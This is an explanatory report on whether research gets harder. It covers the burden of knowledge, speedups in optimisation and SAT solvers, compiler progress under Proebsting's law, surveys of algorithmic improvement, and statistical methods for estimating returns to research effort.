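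Fishing out, by contrast, is a property of the field. In Kortum's model, the number of random draws needed for a breakthrough does not depend on how quickly the researchers learned their trade.

Data on human researchers can't easily separate the two explanations, because both make progress slow down as knowledge accumulates, so both are included in beta. The two would have different effects on researchers that can be copied, such as AI systems. Every person who enters a field has to learn it from scratch, but a developer can train an AI system once and then run thousands of copies, each with everything the original learned. One system can also know several fields, which would reduce the need for large teams. A thousand copies can make a thousand times as many attempts, but copying doesn't reduce the number of attempts the next improvement takes, so it doesn't address fishing out.

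A beta estimated from human research may therefore be too high for AI researchers, and r too low. If the burden of knowledge accounted for half of the US economy's beta of 3.1, removing it would raise r from 0.32 to about 0.65. The burden would have to account for more than two thirds of beta for r to exceed 1. Jones's evidence doesn't show whether it does because, as Fort and colleagues note, he did not connect inventors' ages and team sizes to economic output in the data. Training might also get more expensive as knowledge grows, even if developers pay for it only once.

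### What survives

For chips, the measured decline in research productivity remains after every correction based on data. The objections also raise r, the number of times transistor counts double for each doubling of effective research effort, because a smaller increase in effort has to account for the same progress. If semiconductor research grew 8-fold and the average researcher's ability halved, effective effort doubled only twice while the number of transistors doubled about 21.5 times. That would put r near 11, about twice the original estimate. Ideas for denser chips did get harder to find, but perhaps much more slowly than the 18-fold figure suggests.

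The estimate for the whole economy is less certain, but only a large error would push r above 1. Subtracting Ekerdt and Wu's 1.2% a year from the growth of US research effort leaves about 3.1% a year. Total factor productivity grew by about 1.65% a year, so r is roughly 0.5. For r to reach 1, true productivity growth would have to average nearly twice the recorded rate over eight decades, a period that began long before Wikipedia and free internet search.

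## How much faster have mathematical solvers become through better algorithms?

Progress can be measured more cleanly in software than in chips or whole economies, because an old program often still runs decades later and anyone can time it against its successor on the same computer. Any difference in speed then comes from the software alone. Researchers have done this for solvers, programs that find the best answer to a mathematical problem and prove that no better one exists. On problems that solvers from around 2001 could already handle, better algorithms made linear programming about 9 times faster by 2020 and integer programming about 50 times faster, while computers became about 20 times faster. The gains from better algorithms were much larger in the 1990s.

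### What the solvers do

Solving a linear program means finding the quantities that give the highest profit or the lowest cost within a set of limits, when every relationship is a simple proportion. A refinery might use one to decide how much of each fuel to make from its crude oil. Geometrically, the limits enclose a many-sided solid, and one of its corners is always a best solution. The simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, moves from corner to better corner until no neighbouring corner is better. Barrier methods, which grew out of a 1984 paper by Narendra Karmarkar, move through the interior instead.

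A mixed-integer program also requires some of the quantities to be whole numbers, such as 1 for an open warehouse and 0 for a closed one, which makes it far harder to solve. The solver first ignores this requirement and solves the linear program. If a warehouse comes out at 0.4, the solver splits the problem in two, one with the warehouse closed and one with it open, and repeats the process on each. The resulting tree can have millions of branches, although the solver can discard any branch that can't beat the best whole-number solution so far. Solvers also shrink the tree by adding cutting planes, which are extra constraints that exclude fractional solutions but no whole-number ones.

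SAT solvers take a logical formula and look for true or false values for its variables that make the whole formula true, or prove that none exist.

All three fields have public collections of test problems, and many old solvers survive. *SAT Heritage* (Audemard, Paulevé and Simon, 2020) describes an archive for building and running more than a thousand SAT solvers, some from the early 1990s.

### Bixby's tests of commercial solvers

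The best-known measurements come from the mathematician Robert Bixby, who co-founded two companies that sell solvers, CPLEX in 1987 and Gurobi in 2008. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, reports that linear programming software became 3,300 times faster between 1988 and 2004, independently of the computer. Machines became 1,600 times faster over the same period. Compounded yearly, that is:

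software: 3,300^(1/16) ≈ 1.66, or 66% a year

hardware: 1,600^(1/16) ≈ 1.59, or 59% a year

Moore's law, compounded the same way, is 41% a year. The software figure is based on the fastest of three algorithms for each problem, so it measures what a well-informed user could achieve. Together the two factors make solvers about five million times faster. A company blog post by Bixby (2020), *Mathematical Optimization Past Present and Future Part 2*, credits the whole speedup to algorithms, which is wrong according to the 2012 paper's accounting.

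*Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015), a set of slides, compares three versions of the CPLEX solver on a production-planning problem with 401,640 constraints and about 1.6 million variables. On the same type of computer, the 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59 seconds. All three used Dantzig's 1947 algorithm, so the 43,500-fold gain came entirely from better ways of carrying it out. In the mid-1980s, many specialists had thought linear programming software was about as good as it would get.

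Bixby ran twelve versions of CPLEX, released between 1991 and 2007, on 1,892 mixed-integer programs from industry and academia. He used identical machines for every version and limited each problem to 30,000 seconds (a little over eight hours). He compared each version with the next, averaged the speedups, and multiplied the eleven averages together to get a total speedup of more than 29,000-fold, or about 90% a year.

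*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) uses a longer version of this series, covering 21 years, and finds a doubling every 13 months. That is the same 90% a year, and the growth looks very steady on a chart. Moore's law delivered about a 1,500-fold gain over the same years.

### The backlog of 1998

The yearly average includes two large jumps. A 1994 release made CPLEX about 5.5 times faster, as a variant of the simplex algorithm called dual simplex matured, and a 1998 release brought a speedup of more than 10 times. Together, the two releases account for about 39% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Even without these jumps, CPLEX became about 530 times faster over the other nine releases, roughly a doubling per release or 48% a year.

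The 1998 jump came mostly from older research. Ralph Gomory had published a cutting-plane algorithm in the 1950s, and research teams had shown in 1983 and 1987 that cutting planes could solve real problems that ordinary commercial software could not. Yet commercial solvers still relied on methods from the 1970s. Ed Rothberg and Zonghao Gu, who had recently joined CPLEX, then built as many of the neglected ideas as they could into one release, including a new implementation of Gomory's cuts. Bixby calls this mining the theoretical backlog.

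The tenfold gain in 1998 drew on about thirty years of research, and spread over those years it amounts to 8% a year. Calculating research productivity for 1998 alone would therefore show a misleadingly large rise. The jump also makes the 1990s look too good compared with later decades, which could not draw on the same backlog.

### Twenty years of progress on one machine

Bixby had a commercial interest in the results, and each of his tests followed a single company's product. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) instead compared the best old solver for each problem with the best new one. The old solvers were versions of CPLEX, Xpress and MOSEK from 2000 to 2003. The new ones were recent versions of the same three products plus Gurobi and COPT, with MOSEK and COPT used only for linear programs. All the solvers ran on the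 same modern desktop computer.

To measure the hardware speedup separately, Koch and colleagues used CPLEX's specialised routine for network-flow problems, which takes exactly the same number of steps in the 2000 and 2019 versions. In their slide deck, 16 such problems took an average of 1,146 seconds on an 870 MHz Pentium III, a processor from around 2000, and 56 seconds on the modern machine, a 20-fold speedup. When the modern machine's other cores were busy, the average rose to 121 seconds and the speedup fell to about 9-fold. A test of a barrier method on 33 linear programs gave a 21-fold speedup.

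| | Linear programs | Mixed-integer programs |
|---|---|---|
| Test problems | 60 | 339 |
| Solved by both old and new within 24 hours | 56 | 105 |
| Speedup from software | 9 | 50 |
| Speedup from hardware | 20 | 20 |
| Combined | 180 | 1,000 |
| Software speedup per year | 12% | 22% |

Over two decades, hardware contributed more than software to speedups in linear programming, but less than software in integer programming. The hardware gain averaged about 16% a year.

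The split between hardware and software gains is less clear than the table suggests. The new solvers could use eight processor cores, while the old integer solvers could use only one, so part of the software gain depends on hardware that did not exist in ordinary computers in 2001. Solver companies had also tuned their recent versions on the test problems, which Koch and colleagues say probably exaggerates progress.

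The 50-fold speedup also leaves out the largest gains, because it covers only problems the old solvers could finish. Of the 240 integer programs in the 2017 edition of MIPLIB, the standard public benchmark, the old solvers failed on 149 even with 24 hours on the modern machine. The new solvers solved all 149, typically in under two minutes and in 123 cases in less than ten minutes. (One passage of the paper gives the number as 156, but the 62% beside it matches 149.) A faster computer would not have closed this gap. Only 14 problems took the old solvers between two hours and a full day, so on a machine 12 times as fast they would have solved few more problems within two hours.

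### Why the average depends on the problems

Speedups vary enormously around the average. Koch and colleagues compare the old solvers on the Pentium III with the new ones on the modern machine, so these speedups include the 20-fold hardware gain. One airline-style scheduling problem, nw04, became only 33 times faster. Another problem, neos-1171737, went from 32 hours to 2.7 seconds, a factor of almost 44,000. The old solver explored 28,354 branches, while the new one solved it without branching. Most modern techniques reduce the number of branches, so they help little on problems that never needed many.

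Earlier studies that Koch and colleagues review also found the largest gains on the hardest problems. Between 1997 and 2002, CPLEX became 12 times faster on the average integer program, but 528 times faster on those that had taken more than 27 hours. In the following decade it became 4.7 times faster on average and up to 79 times faster on problems that had been hard for the 2002 version.

How a test counts unsolved problems matters just as much. If an old solver would need 100 days for a problem that a new one solves in 10 seconds, the true speedup is 864,000 times. With a time limit of 30,000 seconds, the measured speedup is only 3,000 times, so raising the limit raises the measured speedup. On MIPLIB 2017, Koch and colleagues measure a speedup of 37 times with a one-hour limit and 335 times with a 24-hour limit. If each failure counts as taking 100 times the limit, as some scoring rules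 allow, the 24-hour figure becomes 8,125.

Bixby's figure of 29,000 has a subtler problem. Andrea Lodi compared the first and last CPLEX versions of that series directly, on 1,734 problems with the same time limit, and found an average speedup of only 68. Multiplying the speedups between successive versions would give the same figure as the direct comparison if every comparison used the same problems, but Bixby left out of each one any problem that neither version could solve. If a release triples the speed on the fifth of problems that can be solved, while the rest hit the time limit under both versions, the average speedup over all problems is 3^0.2, or about 1.25, but Bixby's method gives 3.

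The direct comparison understates progress on hard problems because it stops the old solver at a time limit, while the chained one relies on the assumption that hard problems would have gained as much as easy ones did. Lodi's count of solved problems is more robust. With the same time limit and hardware, the 1991 version solved 15% of 1,852 problems and the 2007 version solved 67%.

Combined speedup figures can also overstate the hardware gain. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper that uses integer programming, multiplies a 780,000-fold software gain since 1991 by a 570,000-fold hardware gain since 1993 to get a total of 450 billion. Bixby's slides from the same year put the software gain since 1991 at 1.1 million, and estimate that current software on a 1991 machine would be about 400 times faster than 1991 software on a current machine. Those figures imply that hardware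 improved about 2,800-fold, roughly 1/200 of the gain used in the statistics paper.

### Old SAT solvers on new machines

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, carried out a version of Bixby's thought experiment about choosing between old software and an old machine. They compared a 1999 Pentium III, with a clock speed of 467 MHz, with a 2019 server. On each they ran three old solvers, Grasp (1996), zChaff (2001) and siege (2003), and three new ones, Glucose (2016), CaDiCaL (2019) and MapleSat (2019). Each solver had 900 seconds per problem on 200 problems from SAT competitions, chosen to be hard but not hopeless for the old equipment.

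| Problems solved, out of 200 | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| Average of the three new solvers | 94 | 191 |
| Solved by at least one old solver | 87 | 124 |
| Solved by at least one new solver | 124 | 198 |

New solvers on the old computer solved an average of 94 problems, compared with 80 for old solvers on the new computer. The two groups tied at 124 when counting every problem solved by at least one solver in the group. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware for SAT solving.

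The experiment counts solved problems, not speedups, so its results can't be converted directly into a yearly rate. A rough estimate assumes that hardware made SAT solvers 20 to 40 times faster over the two decades. The lower figure is Koch and colleagues' estimate for optimisation software, and the upper one is double that because the experiment's Pentium III had about half the clock speed of theirs. If software contributed about as much as hardware, it improved by 16% to 20% a year, close to the 22% for integer programming.

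Software and hardware also reinforced each other. Replacing only the computer added 27 solved problems on average and replacing only the solvers added 41, but replacing both added 138. MapleSat solved the most problems on the 2019 machine (195) but the fewest of the new solvers on the old one (77). Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it closely to modern processors. Grasp solved 73 problems on the old machine and 76 on the new one, so twenty years of hardware progress barely helped it. Both the ranking of SAT solvers and the gain from better algorithms therefore depend on the computer used.

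### Has progress slowed?

These are the main estimates, each converted to a compound yearly rate:

| Problem type | Period | Comparison | Software speedup | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1988–2004 | Bixby, CPLEX, best of three algorithms | 3,300 | 66% |
| Linear | 2001–2020 | Koch and colleagues, best available solvers | 9 | 12% |
| Mixed-integer | 1991–2007 | Bixby, CPLEX, multiplied steps | 29,000 | 90% |
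| Mixed-integer | 1991–2007 | Lodi, CPLEX, direct | 68 | 30% |
| Mixed-integer | 1997–2002 | CPLEX, direct | 12 | 64% |
| Mixed-integer | 2002–2012 | CPLEX, direct | 4.7 | 17% |
| Mixed-integer | 2009–2017 | Bixby, Gurobi, multiplied steps | 43 | 60% |
| Mixed-integer | 2001–2020 | Koch and colleagues, best available solvers | 50 | 22% |

Progress in linear programming slowed sharply. Bixby wrote in 2012 that the standard algorithms had seen essentially no improvement since 2004, and he repeated this in 2015 and 2017. Koch and colleagues still find a ninefold speedup since 2001, partly from better preprocessing and barrier methods that use several cores. They add that individual algorithms often did not get faster, but the best time across algorithms for a given problem improved.

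The trend in integer programming is harder to judge because the methods differ. The two direct CPLEX comparisons show annual improvement falling from 64% to 17%, but the earlier period includes the 1998 release. Without that release, little of the 12-fold gain would remain, and the underlying rate may hardly have changed.

Gurobi's own figures suggest that progress later slowed. An updated version of the slides by Bixby (2017), *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, reports a 43-fold gain from version 1.0 to version 7.0. In November 2022, Gurobi claimed a gain of just over 75-fold since version 1.1. Together, these figures imply a gain of about 1.7-fold over the intervening five years, or 12% a year, compared with 60% a year before.

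Changes in the test problems may have distorted this comparison. Bixby's estimate of the speedup from Gurobi 1.0 to 5.0 fell from 16.2 times in 2012 to 12.8 in 2015 and 9.3 in 2017, although the software versions were the same. If later tests reduced the estimated early gains further, progress after 2017 was faster than 12% a year. Comparisons between consecutive releases avoid this problem and give similar results. Version 10.0, from 2022, was 13% faster than its predecessor on integer programs, and 24% faster on those that took more than 100 seconds. Gurobi reports a 16% gain on such hard problems for version 13.0, from November 2025. The company now issues about one numbered release a year, whereas several releases between 2009 and 2017 doubled the speed.

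Progress in SAT solvers may have slowed as well, but the benchmark makes it hard to tell. On the 2019 computer, the best solver from 2003 or 2004 solved 93 of the 200 problems, MiniSat (2008) solved 178 and MapleSat (2019) solved 195. Most of the gain came within about five years, but later solvers had little room to improve because so few problems were left.

Slower growth means lower research productivity unless research effort fell too. These studies don't count solver researchers, but the field seems to have grown. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* lists new products from Cardinal Operations, Alibaba, Huawei and Lenovo since 2019, some of which now rank near the top of public benchmarks. Koch and colleagues also observe that each added algorithmic idea helps a smaller share of problems, as we would expect if ideas were being fished out. This evidence doesn't give a value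 for r, which Epoch AI has tried to estimate for SAT solvers and linear programming.

### Solvers on graphics processors

In 2020, according to Koch and colleagues, none of the leading solvers used graphics processors (GPUs), chips that perform thousands of simple calculations at once. Simplex and barrier methods repeatedly solve large systems of equations in which most coefficients are zero, which is hard to divide among thousands of cores. Newer solvers use the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG), which only needs to multiply the table of constraints by a list of numbers repeatedly. It takes many more steps, but a GPU can do each one very quickly.

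PDHG has improved quickly. *cuPDLPx* (2025) reports speedups of 2 to 6 times over an earlier GPU solver. Gurobi added PDHG in version 13.0 for some very large linear programs, on both CPUs and GPUs, and recommends it especially when a low-accuracy answer is enough.

GPU solvers have had mixed results against the best conventional software. *D-PDLP* (2026) compares solvers on a public benchmark maintained by Hans Mittelmann, at a loose accuracy of about one part in ten thousand. The commercial solver COPT, using simplex and barrier methods, solved 50 problems. The GPU solvers solved 46 and took about twice as long on average. *H-PDLP* (2026) tests a newer GPU solver on 49 problems from the same benchmark. It solved all of them at the loose accuracy and 45 or 47 at a tolerance ten thousand times tighter, depending on whether a separate program simplified the problems first. In the same paper's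 tests, Gurobi's barrier method on ordinary processors solved 42 or 45.

GPU solvers may end the stagnation that Bixby described in linear programming, at least for very large problems. Integer programming will probably gain less, because a branching solver solves thousands of closely related linear programs, and simplex can start each one from the corner where the last one finished. Bixby considers barrier methods generally impractical for this because they lack such a starting point, and PDHG does not produce a corner solution. Faster GPU methods would help most with the roughly 2% of real integer programs that Bixby found blocked by a single difficult linear program.

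## Have compilers and other fields of algorithm research run out of improvements?

Solvers may not be typical of software. Improvements to compilers, which translate human-written code into instructions for a processor, make that code run only about 1% to 5% faster each year. In the broadest survey of algorithms, almost half of the problems have seen little or no improvement since they were first solved, while a seventh have seen gains larger than any hardware could provide. For some of the stagnant problems, a proof rules out any substantially better method.

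### What an optimising compiler does

A literal translation of a program is slow, so an optimising compiler also rewrites it into a faster program that gives the same results. It works out constants in advance, copies short functions into the places that call them, and keeps frequently used values in the processor's fastest storage. It can also combine repeated arithmetic into vector instructions, which process several numbers at once. Many of the rewrites are tiny. Lopes and Regehr (2018), in *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers*, give the example of replacing "not a and not b" with "not (a or b)" to save one operation.

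The two most widely used C compilers are GCC and Clang, which is part of the LLVM project. Both let the user choose how many optimisations to apply, from -O0 (none) to -O3 (nearly all). Higher levels usually produce faster programs but take longer to compile.

### Proebsting's law and its tests

In 1998 the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting proposed, half in jest, that compiler advances double computing power every 18 years. *Yannis' Law and Proebsting's law* (2005), a blog post, reproduces his argument. Run a set of programs with the compiler's optimisations switched on and again with them off, and the ratio of the two speeds is everything that compiler optimisation has ever contributed. Proebsting assumed a ratio of 4 and 36 years of research:

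4 = 2 × 2, so two doublings in 36 years, or one every 18 years

yearly gain: 2^(1/18) ≈ 1.04, or 4% a year

Hardware was improving by about 60% a year at the time, so he suggested that researchers might do better to work on making programmers more productive.

Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, ran the experiment on a 600 MHz workstation with two standard sets of test programs. Optimisation made eight everyday programs, such as a file compressor and a Go player, 3.3 times faster on average. It made nine scientific programs 8.1 times faster on average, with individual gains from 3.5 to 17 times. Scott dates the start of research on optimising compilers to 1955, which gives a yearly gain of 2.8% for the everyday programs and 4.9% for the scientific ones. The scientific figure may be too high, because he took the optimised speeds from the manufacturer and measured the unoptimised ones with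 a different compiler.

Lopes and Regehr call this kind of test "obvious but wrong", because "unoptimized" has no objective meaning. A compiler that produces wasteful code at -O0 gets a better ratio without any progress in optimisation. The test can also understate progress, since Scott's compiler still made some improvements with optimisation switched off. A sound test would run old and new compilers on the same programs and the same machine, but it is hard to find compilers decades apart that support both. Lopes and Regehr suspect even 4% a year is too high.

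Two more recent tests compare compiler versions directly. *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), a blog post with the same title as Scott's paper, tests LLVM 2.7, from 2010, against LLVM 11, from 2020, on a library for processing 3D graphics. The newer compiler made most routines 10% to 20% faster and a few slightly slower, and it took 2.2 times as long to compile them at the higher optimisation levels. The author calls the test unscientific and notes that programmers had already tuned the library by hand, which leaves a compiler less to improve.

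*Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems* (2025) compares GCC 5 with GCC 14, released nine years later, on an automatically generated program. At -O3, the program ran in 27% less time with the newer compiler. Compiling it took 42% longer.

| Test | Period | Speedup | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proebsting, assumed | 36 years | 4 | 4% |
| Scott, everyday programs | 1955–2001 | 3.3 | 2.8% |
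| Scott, scientific programs | 1955–2001 | 8.1 | 4.9% |
| LLVM 2.7 to 11, graphics library | 2010–2020 | 1.1 to 1.2 | 0.9% to 1.8% |
| GCC 5 to 14, one synthetic program | nine years | 1.37 | 3.6% |

The GCC result is close to Proebsting's figure, and the LLVM result is well below it. But each test used so little code that the difference may come more from the programs tested than from the compilers. The table therefore can't show whether progress has slowed.

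Gains from single releases are just as uneven. Phoronix's *LLVM Clang 22 Compiler Performance Largely Unchanged Over Clang 21* (2026) found little difference between the two versions. ServeTheHome measured the effect of switching to LLVM 22 on SPEC CPU 2026, a new set of standard test programs. Most of the programs barely sped up, but a few more than doubled in speed, and the site expects more such jumps over the next several years. Compiler developers may therefore be learning to handle particular test programs, which would make the results overstate progress on other software. Chipmakers' own figures for GCC 15 are about 4% or higher. Christina (2025), in *GCC 15*, reports gains of 3% to 5% on Arm processors, and Intel (2025) reports 11% on scientific programs at -O2.

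None of these tests includes a count of compiler researchers, so none gives a value for r. r would exceed 1 only if research effort had grown more slowly than the speed of compiled code, which rose about 4% a year. That seems unlikely because the field grew along with the computer industry, although a good part of the effort went into things other than speed.

### Why compilers gained less than solvers

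Better algorithms made integer programming solvers about 22% faster each year over two decades. A solver can use any method to find the answer, so a new idea can eliminate almost all of the work, whereas a compiler has to keep to the method the programmer chose. *Foundations of scientific research* (2012), a set of lecture notes, says that optimising compilers mostly speed up a program by a constant factor and don't usually improve its underlying algorithm. For example, a compiler can make a slow sorting algorithm run faster, but it usually won't replace it with a better one.

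The compiler must also preserve the program's results exactly, including rounding errors. Adding three decimal numbers in a different order can change the last digit, so by default GCC may not reorder the additions even when another order would be much faster. Jambor, Hubička and colleagues write in *Advanced Optimization and New Capabilities of GCC 15* that programs often run markedly slower than necessary because of such rules. The compiler can't detect which users don't need strict arithmetic, so those users have to switch the rules off themselves.

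A compiler also does not normally know which parts of a program will run most often. In profile-guided optimisation, a user supplies this information by running the program once, recording what happens, and compiling it again with the record. In the study of GCC versions, the same generated programs often ran twice as fast when Clang had a record of a similar run. The benefit shrank as the real run differed more from the recorded one, and one program ran slower than it would have without a record.

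Hardware limits the gains too. Intel attributes most of its 11% gain to GCC 15 using vector instructions in more loops. Processors already had those instructions, and once a compiler uses them everywhere it can, further gains of this kind require new hardware. Some ideas also move from compilers into processors, as *Moore's Law of Code Optimization* (2015) points out, and then count as hardware progress.

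It is uncertain how much compilers can still improve. Optimisations interact, so their order matters, and trying every order would take too long. *Beyond the Phase Ordering Problem* (2024) describes a method that searches much more thoroughly than ordinary compilers do. On a selection of files, the code it produced ran over 20% faster than LLVM's and over 30% faster than GCC's. At Proebsting's rate, gains of that size would take five to seven years. New optimisations could add to these gains, because the search only combines known ones.

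Compiler developers also have other work, which Lopes and Regehr say includes fixing bugs, supporting new languages and processors, and responding to Spectre and Meltdown, two security flaws in processors. GCC 15 alone added a new version of the C language and support for many recent chips. Other researchers have worked on correctness. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) describes CompCert, a C compiler with a mathematical proof that its translation preserves the program's meaning. Its code ran 12% slower than GCC's at -O2, which put CompCert about three years behind on speed, but that comparison doesn't count the proof as an improvement.

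Researchers have begun using language models to write and optimise low-level code, and correctness is an obstacle there as well. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey, covers several systems that make programs 3.0% to 8.5% smaller than LLVM's most aggressive size setting does, though on different test programs. One 2025 system that writes code for graphics processors got 82% of its programs right, with an average speedup of only 1.1 times.

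### A hundred families of algorithms

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, surveyed 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers instead of relying on case studies. They found 113 algorithm families, each containing all the algorithms that solve the same problem exactly. They count an algorithm as an improvement if its worst-case number of steps grows more slowly with the size of the input than before. A method that takes n² steps on n items needs a trillion steps for a million items, while one that takes n log n steps needs about 20 million.

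By this definition, each family has had on average only 1.44 improvements since its first algorithm. Just under half of the families show little or no progress even on large problems. At the other extreme, 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, usually because the first algorithm took exponentially many steps and a later one did not. In between, the result depends on the size of the problem, because a better growth rate is worth more on larger inputs:

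| Size of the problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 18% | 6% |
| One million | 30% | 15% |
| One billion | 43% | 28% |

The median family overtakes hardware only at about a trillion items.

Progress in algorithms comes in rare jumps. The maximum subarray problem asks for the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. Ulf Grenander posed it in 1977 with a method that took n³ steps for a list of n numbers, and within two years he and Michael Shamos had cut this to n² and then to n log n. In 1982 Joseph Kadane found a method that takes n steps, and nobody has improved on that growth rate since. For a million numbers, the Computing Community Consortium (2024) puts the total gain at a trillion-fold, compared with about 30,000-fold for hardware over 30 years.

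Most algorithm families go much longer without an improvement. Sherry and Thompson estimate that an algorithm taking n³ steps had a 1.55% chance per year of being replaced by one taking n², an average wait of about 65 years. The chance of going from n² to n was 0.5% per year. The idea production function describes smooth growth, so it fits poorly for a single family, where improvements are rare. It works better for a field such as integer programming, where many separate improvements add up.

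The trillion-fold figure also depends on a weak starting point. On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, Grenander's first method would take about 32 years to process a million numbers, so nobody would have used it at that size. A comparison with the first published algorithm therefore includes gains over methods that were never practical.

The survey leaves out improvements that reduce the work by a constant factor, run it on many processors at once, or help only on typical inputs. That excludes almost everything compilers achieve, as well as the large gains CPLEX made while still using Dantzig's 1947 algorithm. Some of the families that look stagnant may therefore have become much faster in practice. Sherry and Thompson checked whether better growth rates led to more steps elsewhere, and found almost no such effect in the 65% of families where they could count steps. Matrix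 multiplication is an exception, because the methods with the best growth rates since 1990 have such large overheads that, as far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has ever used them.

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a 2013 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, instead tracked performance in a few fields, including logic problems, factoring and chess. She found that gains from better algorithms were broadly comparable to gains from hardware. Fields with existing performance records are probably more active than average, and Sherry and Thompson object that chess ratings don't measure progress on an exactly defined problem. But Grace's measure captures practical gains that their survey leaves out. The blog post *Why does hardware grow like algorithms?* suggests that algorithms and hardware improve at similar rates because there are always plenty of ideas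 for better algorithms, and faster computers let researchers test more of them.

### When no better algorithm can exist

In the 1970s researchers found algorithms for 23 new families and improved 34% of the families already known, and both rates fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson offer three possible reasons: some algorithms were already optimal, the easy improvements had already been found, or researchers had moved to approximate methods. The idea production function covers only the second.

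A lower bound is a proof that every possible algorithm for a problem needs at least a certain number of steps. An algorithm for the maximum subarray problem must read all n numbers, because any number it skipped could have changed the answer. Kadane's method is therefore already as fast as possible, up to a constant factor.

Sorting by comparing pairs of items has a more precise bound. A list of n names can start in any of n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the algorithm has to tell them all apart. A comparison has two outcomes, so in the worst case it rules out at most half of the orders that remain. Sorting therefore takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons:

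lower bound for a million names: about 18.49 million comparisons

merge sort, worst case: about 18.95 million comparisons

Merge sort dates from the 1940s, and no later method can save more than about 2.5% of its worst-case comparisons, however many researchers work on the problem. An idea production function fitted to the early years of a field with such a limit would predict that growth keeps slowing but never stops.

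A lower bound applies only to the problem it describes, so researchers can get around it by changing the problem. Counting sort uses each item's value to work out where it belongs instead of comparing items. When the values fall in a limited range, the number of steps it takes is proportional to n. Sherry and Thompson treat it as a separate family. Researchers can also accept an approximate answer. The best exact method for building an optimal binary search tree, a structure for looking things up quickly, dates from 1971 and takes n log n steps. By 1989 there was a method that takes only n steps, but it doesn't guarantee the best tree.

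Proofs like these exist for only some problems. Sherry and Thompson do not say how many of their stagnant families are provably optimal, and they list neglect and difficulty as other possible causes. Nobody knows, for example, whether the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, has an exact algorithm whose running time does not grow exponentially. A family with no progress for 40 years may have no room left to improve, or it may still see a jump like the one in 1982.

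### Gains left unclaimed

Ordinary software is far from these limits. Charles Leiserson and colleagues argued in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020) that as Moore's law fades, large gains are still available from better algorithms, specialized hardware, and rewriting programs to suit the machines they run on. Programmers have mostly written software to save their own time, and for decades faster chips hid the resulting inefficiency.

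The forum post *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* gives a small example. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers took over two minutes with simple loops in Python and about 40 milliseconds with a standard numerical library, more than 3,000 times faster. The speedup required no new idea, and anyone already using the library would gain nothing from it.

Some speedups that compilers already offer also go unused. SUSE, which makes a version of the Linux operating system, measured a 16.5% speedup on everyday programs from combining profile-guided optimisation with a technique that optimises all of a program's files together. GCC already has both features, and the speedup equals about four years of progress at Proebsting's rate. SUSE uses profiles for only selected packages in its Tumbleweed system, because each one needs a representative trial run. By default, GCC also produces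 code that will run on the earliest processors of a given type, so the code doesn't use newer vector instructions.

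## How are returns to research effort estimated, and what does computer chess show?

Erdil and colleagues' survey compares four ways of estimating r, the returns to research effort, and these need very different amounts of data. There are good records of how fast solvers and compilers improved, but very little on how much work went into them. The chess engine Stockfish has records of both. Its developers have logged the tests of their proposed changes since 2013, and they measure the engine's playing strength every few weeks. From these records, Erdil and colleagues estimate that r is about 0.83, a little under the threshold of 1, though the margin of error extends above 1.

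### From two growth rates to a full history

The simplest method divides the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of research effort, which gives r on the steady path. Between 1948 and 2014, US total factor productivity grew 1.41% a year and research effort grew 5.15% a year, so this method gives an r of 0.27.

The ratio is misleading when a field is not growing at its steady rate. Suppose a team of constant size starts work on a new technology and improves it by 10% in the first year. Effort has not grown, so the ratio is infinite, even if the next 10% will take three years. Young fields tend to grow faster than their steady rate, and when they do, the ratio overestimates r.

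Linear regression uses the whole history instead of two averages. Taking logarithms turns the idea production function into a sum:

log(growth rate of A) = log(theta) − beta × log(A) + lambda × log(E)

With enough observations, a standard regression gives the best-fitting lambda and beta. The method only works if the technology improves in every interval, because zero and negative growth rates have no logarithm. US productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, so Erdil and colleagues could not apply the method to it.

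Maximum likelihood estimation allows for setbacks and sudden jumps. The researcher adds random shocks to the equation, then searches for the lambda, beta and shock size that make the observed history most probable. The researcher also has to choose what kind of shocks to add. Two versions that differ only in whether people working at the same time experience the same shocks can give substantially different values of r.

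For many fields, the only data on output is a single average, such as a ninefold speedup over twenty years. The equation has three unknowns, so one growth rate can't determine them. Bayesian updating starts from a prior, a spread of values that seemed possible beforehand, and gives more weight to those that predict the one observation well. Erdil and colleagues chose a wide prior, with a 90% chance that r lay between 0.027 and 37.5. One data point narrows that range a great deal, but it can't show whether the equation fits the field.

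### Why lambda and beta blur together

Suppose research effort grows 5% a year and a technology grows 10% a year, both perfectly smoothly. The push from extra researchers then exactly cancels the drag from fishing out:

lambda × 5% = beta × 10%

A lambda of 1 with a beta of 0.5 satisfies this, and so does a lambda of 0.4 with a beta of 0.2. Both pairs predict the same history, so a longer history of the same kind would not help distinguish them. Both also have an r of 2, which is why smooth data can be enough to estimate r but not lambda and beta separately. Separating them requires effort to change pace. If effort suddenly doubled, growth would jump from 10% to 20% under the first pair, but only to about 13% under the second.

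The US economy comes close to the smooth case. The correlation between research effort and productivity is 0.974, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. By a rule of thumb in the survey, this multiplies the useful sample size by 1 − 0.974², or about 0.05, so 67 years of data provide only as much information as about three. Maximum likelihood gives a beta of 5.4 (standard error 2.5) and a lambda of 1.3 (standard error 0.8).

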